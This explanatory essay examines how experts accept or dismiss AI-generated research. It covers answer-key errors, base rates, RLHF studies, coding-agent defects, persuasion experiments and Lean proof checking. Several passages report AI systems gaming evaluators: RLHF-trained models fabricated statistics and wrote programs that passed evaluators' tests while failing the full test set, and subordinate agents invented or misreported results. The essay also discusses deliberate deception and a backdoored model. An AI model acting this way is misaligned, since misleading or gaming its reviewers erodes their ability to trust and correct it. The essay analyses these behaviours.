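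Bad writing can lead experts to dismiss a correct result. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a solution to an old problem about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written". A mathematician who takes bad writing as a sign of bad reasoning might have stopped reading early, whether or not the proof was right.

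### When the answer key is wrong

An evaluator with no opinion about AI can still reject a correct answer because the official answer is wrong. Developers often measure AI systems on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that experts prepare in advance. The experts also write the expected answers or, for programming tasks, tests that the program must pass. Mistakes in these answers or tests make the scores less accurate.

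Only some faults in a benchmark cause correct answers to be marked wrong. This happens when the official answer is wrong, or when a test requires a detail missing from the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message. Other faults can inflate scores instead. A test that checks too little accepts faulty programs, and a system's score may be too high if the questions have leaked into its training data.

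Errors in a benchmark's answer key cause more correct answers to be marked wrong as systems improve. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 50 of the official answers are wrong, so that even a perfect system would score only 95%. Assume also that no system gives the same wrong answer as the key. A weak system that answers 20% of all the questions correctly will record 810 failures, of which 10 are actually correct. A strong system that answers 90% correctly will record 145 failures, of which 45 are correct. Someone who studies the strong system's failures to learn about its weaknesses will be looking at a correct answer nearly a third of the time.

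Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes a small version of this problem from the summer of 2026 in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on his blog, the Xena Project. He had asked two AI models to write an account of some established theory, which he wanted in Lean for his project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He passed the document to a group called Logos, which replied that its own AI tool had found a counterexample to one of the claims.

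The tool was right, because the document had described a standard construction incorrectly and Buzzard had missed the mistake when he read it. Scoring the tool on how many of the document's claims it could prove would have counted this correct answer against it. Buzzard learned of the mistake because the tool supplied a counterexample he could look at. If it had only failed to prove the claim, he would have had less reason to suspect the document.

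### When dismissal is reasonable

Experts have limited time, so ignoring a whole class of outputs can be sensible even if they sometimes miss good ones. This depends on the base rate, the share of outputs in that class that are correct or significant.

Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, apply this idea to a leading chemistry journal. They argue that the usefulness of peer review depends on how many submissions were suitable for publication and how many the journal accepted, as well as on whether reviewers' ratings predict later citations. Judging by later citations, they conclude that 78% of the journal's acceptances were correct.

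The numbers in this example are invented to show how much the base rate matters. Suppose experts give each AI output a first reading and flag the ones that seem significant, catching 80% of the significant outputs and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. If *p* is the base rate, the share of all outputs that are significant, then the share of flagged outputs that are significant is 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

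| For every 1,000 outputs | Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Significant outputs | 1 | 300 |
| Significant outputs flagged | 0.8 | 240 |
| Other outputs wrongly flagged | about 50 | 35 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are significant | about 1.6% | about 87% |
| Significant outputs missed | 0.2 | 60 |
| Share of unflagged outputs that are significant | about 0.02% | about 8% |

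At the lower base rate, experts would have to study about 63 flagged outputs in depth to find one that mattered. If each took a week, that would be more than a year's work, and a specialist could reasonably refuse to start. She would lose very little by refusing, because even a full first reading of 5,000 outputs would miss only one significant result.

At a base rate of 30%, almost nine in ten flagged outputs are significant, so each is well worth a week's work. Experts also dismiss far more significant outputs on first reading, because they are no more skilled than before and still miss one in five of a much larger number. The dismissed outputs are worth searching too, since about one in 12 is significant, compared with one in 4,700 before.

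Experts could respond by flagging more outputs. Suppose a looser standard catches 95% of significant outputs but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. At the 30% base rate, experts would miss 15 significant outputs instead of 60, but would wrongly flag 140 others instead of 35. That is probably a good trade if the outputs matter a lot. At the lower base rate, the same standard would be impractical, because only about one in 210 flagged outputs would be significant.

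The example treats every significant output as equally valuable, although finding one cure for blindness may justify years of reading worthless outputs. It also assumes that the experts' accuracy stays constant. As AI systems improve, their wrong answers may become more convincing and their best answers harder to recognise, so the 5% could rise and the 80% could fall.

There is no single base rate for important outputs, because the rate differs between systems and subjects and depends on who chose which outputs to send to experts. The AI system that tried 700 conjectures from Thomas Bloom's list found seemingly new solutions to about 0.7% of them. Headlines are a poor substitute for such counts. In February 2026, after experts had given AI ten research problems to solve in a week, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reported that AI was not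 about to replace mathematicians. Several famous successes followed within months, but people announce successes and rarely publish lists of failed attempts.

An expert who discards everything cannot notice when the base rate of significant outputs changes. She could check a random sample of what she discards. In a sample of 50 unflagged outputs, she would expect to find about four significant ones if the base rate were 30%, and would almost certainly find none if it were 1 in 1,000.

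### Kevin Buzzard's refusal

Buzzard had good reason to be wary of AI-written mathematics. In January 2026, on Lean Zulip, a chat forum for users of Lean, he recalled a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which are the subject of a famous open problem. He thought people had given the claim extra credence because the man behind it had once been associated with DeepMind. Buzzard dismissed it on the first day, when the man posted Lean code that didn't compile. By his account, the claim was discredited within hours, but people kept talking about it, and a journalist contacted him about it.

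On 11 July 2026 Buzzard received a message saying that OpenAI's model Sol had found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity, the element that leaves everything unchanged. Grothendieck asked whether a similar rule holds for group schemes, which are more abstract objects from algebraic geometry. Sol's claimed counterexample was a group scheme of order 4 that would break this rule.

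The message came with a 12-page document. Buzzard replied immediately that he wasn't reading informal mathematics written by AI, and asked for the whole argument in Lean. Four hours later the sender reported that Fable, a model from Anthropic, had formalised it in 1,076 lines. Buzzard looked through the file to check that it wouldn't damage his computer. He then took less than five minutes to confirm that it stated the right claim in standard terms and that Lean accepted the proof.

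Buzzard based his refusal on the document's source, since he hadn't read the argument. If the sender had given up, he would have ignored a correct answer to a question he cared about. But he had said exactly what would change his mind, and meeting that demand took an afternoon. The policy had almost no downside for him and saved him from searching 12 pages for a mistake he might have missed, as he had missed one in the document he sent to Logos.

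The same policy would have done much more harm a few years earlier, when formalising a research argument could take people months. It would also do harm in medicine. The retina specialist can't ask for a version of the proposal about K that a computer can verify in five minutes. If she refuses to read anything written by AI until someone has proved it, she will be waiting for a clinical trial that might need her support to start.

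Some results hardly need such a policy. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture emerged on a Sunday afternoon later that July and had been verified by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026). Once nobody could dispute that it was correct, people argued about whether it mattered. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, said it mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. He may be right, since a counterexample can settle a question without explaining much.

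Grothendieck's question met a similar response. Three days after Buzzard checked the proof, a colleague at Imperial told him that the counterexample had been so easy to find that people clearly hadn't spent enough time on the problem. Buzzard had once spent a week working hard on it himself, but didn't say so. He took the remark to imply that the question had never been very interesting, and put his colleague in the "denial" phase of grief. A neglected problem may be solved at the first serious attempt, but the colleague was inferring the neglect from how easily an AI had solved this one, and an AI can easily solve a problem that people find hard.

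## When do experts accept an output that is wrong?

A retina specialist may miss a good idea if she refuses to read the AI's proposal about compound K, but if she reads it, she may be convinced of a bad one. She can't check every step herself, so she will partly judge the proposal by signs of quality, such as a clear argument, the right terms and citations of relevant papers.

Good writing is weaker evidence that work is sound when an AI wrote it than when a person did, as Terence Tao observed of mathematical writing. Suppose half of all proposals in a field are sound, and people write 90% of the sound ones well but only 30% of the unsound ones. A well-written proposal then has a 75% chance of being sound. If an AI writes 95% of its proposals well whether or not they are sound, that chance falls to 50%. A reviewer who accepts every well-written proposal would accept 30% of the unsound human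 proposals and 95% of the unsound AI proposals.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They add that experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses it to write code in an unfamiliar language. The heart specialist is in the same position when the argument about K involves anything other than the heart.

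### How training for approval affects evaluators

Developers usually train a general AI on people's ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, and adjust the AI so that its answers get high predicted ratings.

Suppose a system answers 100 hard questions and gets 50 right. Raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve 65 in all. Training could raise that to 75 by turning 20 of the wrong answers into correct ones, or by making the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them. The developers would see the same improvement either way. Training tends to favour whichever change is easier, and if the system can't find the right answers, only the second change is possible.

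A wrong output can therefore look right for different reasons. If the AI simply assumes that K reaches the retina, that is an ordinary error. If raters rewarded earlier proposals for sounding sure about such steps, training may have made the AI sound sure about this one too, which is selection for approval. If the AI had worked out that K doesn't reach the retina and left this out so that the committee would approve the trial, that would be deliberate deception.

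In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF selects for approval, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who had programmed in Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

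The team trained the story model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare AI answers. For the programs, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually tried only two or three simple ones.

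| | Stories, specialised reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the specialised reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The increase in accepted wrong outputs was measured only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain it.

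The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. But even when these programs were wrong, they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. One wrong program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt at the same puzzle.

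On the stories, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but its later inventions were more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness instead, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less often when it was wrong.

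### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report serious faults in the story experiment, which they had hoped to build on. During training, the software cut each story so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so the language model had almost no way to earn approval by being right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the language model learned to pick the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

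The researchers then gave the full story to both the system and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but may not fully explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

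Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and asked no people to judge the outputs. Their model still got 28% of its answers wrong, but nobody knows how convincing the wrong answers were. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training for approval can encourage misleading answers, but think Wen's study probably exaggerates the effect. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often lack information too, though the original paper doesn't mention this.

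The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training makes people worse evaluators, but better evidence about what can happen when the system can't learn the truth and the reward doesn't depend on it. A competent developer would avoid that situation when training a model to answer questions about stories. It is harder to avoid with proposals like the one about K, because neither the AI nor its raters know whether the drug reaches the eye until someone measures it there.

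### Confident programmers and silent defects

People also accept wrong outputs that no training has made more convincing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, to complete with an AI coding agent. Participants had to run a set of basic checks on the code before handing it in, and the instructions warned that passing them didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. The researchers controlled whether the agent's first attempt contained a mistake:

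- In two tasks, the code was correct and passed the checks.
- In two tasks, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks.
- In two tasks, it had a blatant defect, which failed the checks and came with a comment that pointed to the problem.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to check its own work without finding anything wrong. Entering a charge and an equal refund was a better test, because the total should then be zero.

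After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked it. The researchers also logged participants' messages, edits and tests, and recorded their eye movements and heart activity.

Participants readily identified the blatant defects, but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the silent defect (4.30) than when they hadn't (4.12).

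Nearly all of them did more than the required checks. The table shows how many silent-defect tasks reached each stage of a successful review.

| Stage | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
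| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Many checks, such as asking the agent to look over its code, were too general to reveal the defect. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect on their screens but didn't realise what it meant. They did better in the second round, after seeing how their first three solutions had scored. They checked about as often as before, but chose better checks and understood the results better. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Some of the improvement may be specific to the experiment, since one participant said the first results made them suspect a trap.

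Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were better indicators of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point more thorough on the one they fixed. Eye movements and heart activity did not reliably indicate success.

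An obvious defect may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. This comparison is fragile because those 11 tasks came from six people.

Most of the participants weren't experts. Twenty-three rated themselves intermediate programmers, seven advanced and six beginners. The advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the beginners fixed 17%, so skill seems to help, though the advanced programmers still missed more than two in five. More experience with AI agents wasn't linked to better results. The overall success rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. One participant said the tasks had felt unimportant and that they would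 check serious work more carefully.

Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects themselves, so they tested whether people notice ordinary errors, not errors that training has made harder to notice. A system trained to pass people's usual checks might produce such defects more often, as Wen's programming model did.

### Being persuaded and being wrong

A system can change people's minds without misleading them, so evidence that AI is persuasive does not necessarily show that it misleads. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI or a human. In three of the experiments, the AI or human tried to change the participant's view on a British policy question. The human persuaders included the best performers from an online tournament, professional canvassers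 and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They were still 4.1 points ahead after the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI systems write messages of human length at human speed.

The experts in this study tried to persuade members of the public recruited online, so the results don't show how easily an AI could convince a pharmacologist of a false claim about pharmacology. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. Policy questions also lack a ground truth that would show whether someone was right to change their mind.

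The study's fact-checking is more relevant to judging truth. An automated system counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed version. The groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Afterwards, people said how much they felt their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

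How honest a partner seemed was therefore a nearly useless guide to accuracy, at least for non-specialists talking to a stranger for about 15 minutes. Specialists may do better in their own fields. To find out, researchers would need to show them true and false claims with equally good AI-written arguments and count how many of each they accepted. If the arguments raised acceptance of true claims much more than of false ones, persuasive AI would make experts better judges.

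When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about lasting beliefs but less reassuring about expert review, because a committee's decision depends on what its members believe when they vote.

### Promising ideas and finished papers

Experts can also overrate ideas that nobody has tried. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had researchers in language processing review ideas without knowing whether an AI or another researcher had written them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel, though slightly less feasible. For a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the results. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly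 more than scores for the human ideas, including on novelty, so the AI's ideas no longer scored higher.

In those first ratings, reviewers overestimated how well the AI's ideas would turn out compared with the human ones. The ratings weren't exactly false acceptances, because an idea can be novel and still fail. Si's reviewers scored novelty itself, whereas reviewers in the grant experiment by Boudreau's team scored likely impact and marked down the most novel proposals. The two results need not conflict, because an expert could call the proposal about K highly original and still refuse to fund it.

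Experts have been much more critical of complete papers written by AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions from two papers that were not yet public. They gave each question to an AI agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

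One question was how to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed there. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He had spent months on the question, so he knew how many other possibilities remained. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, called its experiments "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices the agent had made after the fact.

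Ordinary reviewers rarely know a question that well. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. Reviewers who didn't know which papers were AI-written also scored one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. That score doesn't mean the paper was wrong. It is also weak evidence that the system is reliable, because developers can submit many papers and publicise only those that succeed.

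The two rejections show that specialists can catch weak work by an AI, but these papers were easy to doubt. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, and both reviewers complained about the writing. Because the papers looked weak, the study didn't test how well the reviewers would spot a hidden flaw in a polished paper. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions.

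The study also didn't include a strong AI-written paper, so a reviewer who rejected everything written by AI would have produced the same two results. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewer that the agent consulted while it worked. That reviewer never approved a draft, so they can't tell whether it recognised poor research or would have rejected any draft.

### Deliberate deception

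None of these studies tested whether experts can catch an AI that is deliberately deceiving them. Wen and colleagues showed that their models misled people, but an answer can mislead without any intention behind it. They also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on their programming model, although a similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain cue.

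Perhaps the model had no internal record that its code was wrong, so there was nothing to detect, or the detector may not work on a different kind of model. Either way, a tool that catches deliberately trained bad behaviour could miss answers that have become convincing through selection for approval.

Kirgis and colleagues searched their agents' records for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better, and found none. The agents dropped their more appealing claims when experiments didn't support them. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check such work, caught the problem each time. It is unclear from the records whether any of the five cases were deliberate.

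The cause of a convincing mistake affects which safeguards will work. A second reviewer may well notice an ordinary error that the first one missed. But if the mistake comes from selection for approval, where training has favoured whatever most reviewers find convincing, the second reviewer will probably be convinced too. A deceptive AI might also anticipate how reviewers will check its work and prepare for it. However, if someone measures K in the eye and finds none, the claim that K reaches it is false, whatever led the AI to make that claim.

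## Can a computer check show that an output is correct?

Measuring K in the eye would settle only one step of the argument. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes show whether a whole argument is correct by checking every step. The check works the same way whether the proof comes from a careful professor or from a model whose training has made it good at sounding right.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

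Mathematicians were arguing about computers and proof long before AI wrote any proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their argument left nearly 2,000 cases, too many to work through by hand, so they used a computer.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting their proof meant changing what counted as a proof. He said mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, which meant reading it from beginning to end and finding it convincing, but nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. People who believed the theorem were relying partly on evidence that the machine had worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. The philosopher Paul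 Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that a proof nobody can survey is still a proof. If he was right, a reliable computer check could replace the survey.

People can also struggle to check a proof they can read. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees for the journal *Annals of Mathematics* studied it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. A 1% doubt matters because mathematicians build on each other's results. If a theorem depended on 100 separate results, each 99% certain, the chance that all were right would be only about 37%. Hales concluded that a machine would have to check the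 proof. He announced a project to do this in 2003 and finished it in 2014.

Some computer proofs are far too long for anyone to read. In 2016 the computer scientist Marijn Heule helped produce one that took up 200 terabytes. MIT Technology Review's *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy math problem?* (2021) describes a continuing debate about whether such results add anything to mathematics. The traditional view is that only human ideas do. A computer check can't settle that debate, because it shows only whether a result is true.

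### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement and its proof are separate pieces of code. The statement sets out a claim, and Lean accepts it if it makes sense, even if it is false. Lean accepts the proof only if it establishes that exact statement.

Suppose a mathematician has proved in Lean that the square of any odd number is odd. Lean treats this result as a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is odd, and returns a proof that its square is odd. If she gives it 7 and a proof that 7 is odd, she gets a proof that 49 is odd. If she gives it a proof that 7 is prime instead, Lean rejects the step, because that is a proof of a different claim. A long proof consists of a huge number of such steps, which lead back to a few basic assumptions called axioms.

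Lean checks a proof in two stages. A large, complicated part of the software translates what the author wrote, including any shorthand, into a very simple language. A small program called the kernel then checks the translated proof step by step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without understanding the business. If a mistake in the larger part produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it. People therefore need to trust only the kernel, which is small enough for specialists to examine closely and rewrite independently.

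Authors can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", or add their own axioms. Lean tracks both, so a reviewer can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Mathlib contains over two million lines of carefully curated code and covers most of undergraduate mathematics.

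### Four questions about a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard, who had refused to read an AI's argument until someone put it into Lean, explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, why the words in his title aren't enough on their own. He tells readers to ask four questions, especially if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in ordinary language?
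2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

His example for the first question is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A plausible Lean version is:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

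In words, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* doesn't equal *cⁿ*. But Lean counts zero as a natural number. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0 and *n* is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. The author should have required *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero.

Lean compiles the faulty statement without an error, but the statement has no valid proof, so this mistake couldn't lead anyone to think that Fermat's theorem had been proved. But if someone asked an AI to prove or disprove the statement, the AI could disprove it in one line, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

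A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the code had required *n* to be a multiple of 4. The statement would then be true, and its proof would be little more than an argument that Fermat found in the seventeenth century. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement carefully would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually read the statement easily, but some statements depend on many definitions. When Buzzard wrote his post, stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard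 had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom managed to prove it. The proof does rule out a mistake that removed a group that belongs on the list, because the theorem would then be false and nobody could have proved it. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true, though weaker, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

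Compiling the code can also be hard. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put it in an isolated part of his machine as a precaution, and soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled.

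Lean code that compiles may not prove the statement it appears to prove. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a line that looks like a famous conjecture could mean something else in that file. To catch this, reviewers write the statement in a separate file that the author can't alter and use a tool such as comparator to check that the two statements match.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge tested all four questions. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The zeta function is closely linked to the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the primes are spread out as evenly as they could be.

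Alpöge posted a four-page statement on his website with a link to the proof in Lean. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. He began serious work on the problem on 6 October and reached the result on 16 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he published no ordinary written proof because he thought it would be unreadable. He described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but later apologised for a joke about that figure, so the figure may not be literal.

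The approach began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of mathematical transformations, and he credits Claude with determining how many of them the proof needed.

He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" towards the end. In a footnote he admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) identifies the subject of one of these parts as higher-rank automorphic forms, a topic in number theory.

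An author who said this about an ordinary paper would give referees good reason to stop reading. Here it was almost irrelevant to whether the proof was correct, because nobody had to rely on Alpöge's understanding. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered Buzzard's questions one by one.

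| Question | What the communities reported |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to a separate file that contained the statement and used only Mathlib. |
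| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. |

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contained only the logical steps, with no programs that could interfere with the checking. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

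Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled every file himself and found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Three independent checkers accepted the proof: nanoda in about 28 minutes, con-leche in just over three, and lean4lean after he raised a computation limit that it had reached on five files. He also tested whether he could use the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, because a subtle mistake in the original statement might have shown up there.

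Sutherland's checks also covered a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. They didn't cover every generalisation mathematicians have proposed, so a headline that Alpöge had proved "the generalised Riemann Hypothesis" could mislead.

Hindustan Times had expected the checking to take weeks. It took a day, partly because so many people helped and partly because the question that most needs human judgement, whether the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis, already had an answer. Mathlib's statement is one line long, and Alpöge hadn't written it. The reviewers had to understand that line and the definitions behind it, but not the 17 million lines of proof. A new theorem about objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define would have taken much longer to check, even with a far shorter proof.

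The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Since Alpöge had released only code, it wasn't clear when those two years would begin.

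In December the institute still hadn't decided whether to award him the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). He had called the announcement historic, but expected the proof to take a long time to understand. The prize rules require more than a correct proof, so his caution isn't evidence that the Lean check missed something.

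### What "checked in Lean" meant for 722 manuscripts

The Riemann proof is close to the best case for a computer check. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much messier. The company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts that it considered significant enough. It sorted them into 372 families, which could each contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

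Reports disagree about how much of this work Lean had checked:

- Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code.
- Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the figure from OpenAI's own repository, which is that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.
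- Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about 50% of the results had come out without full verification.

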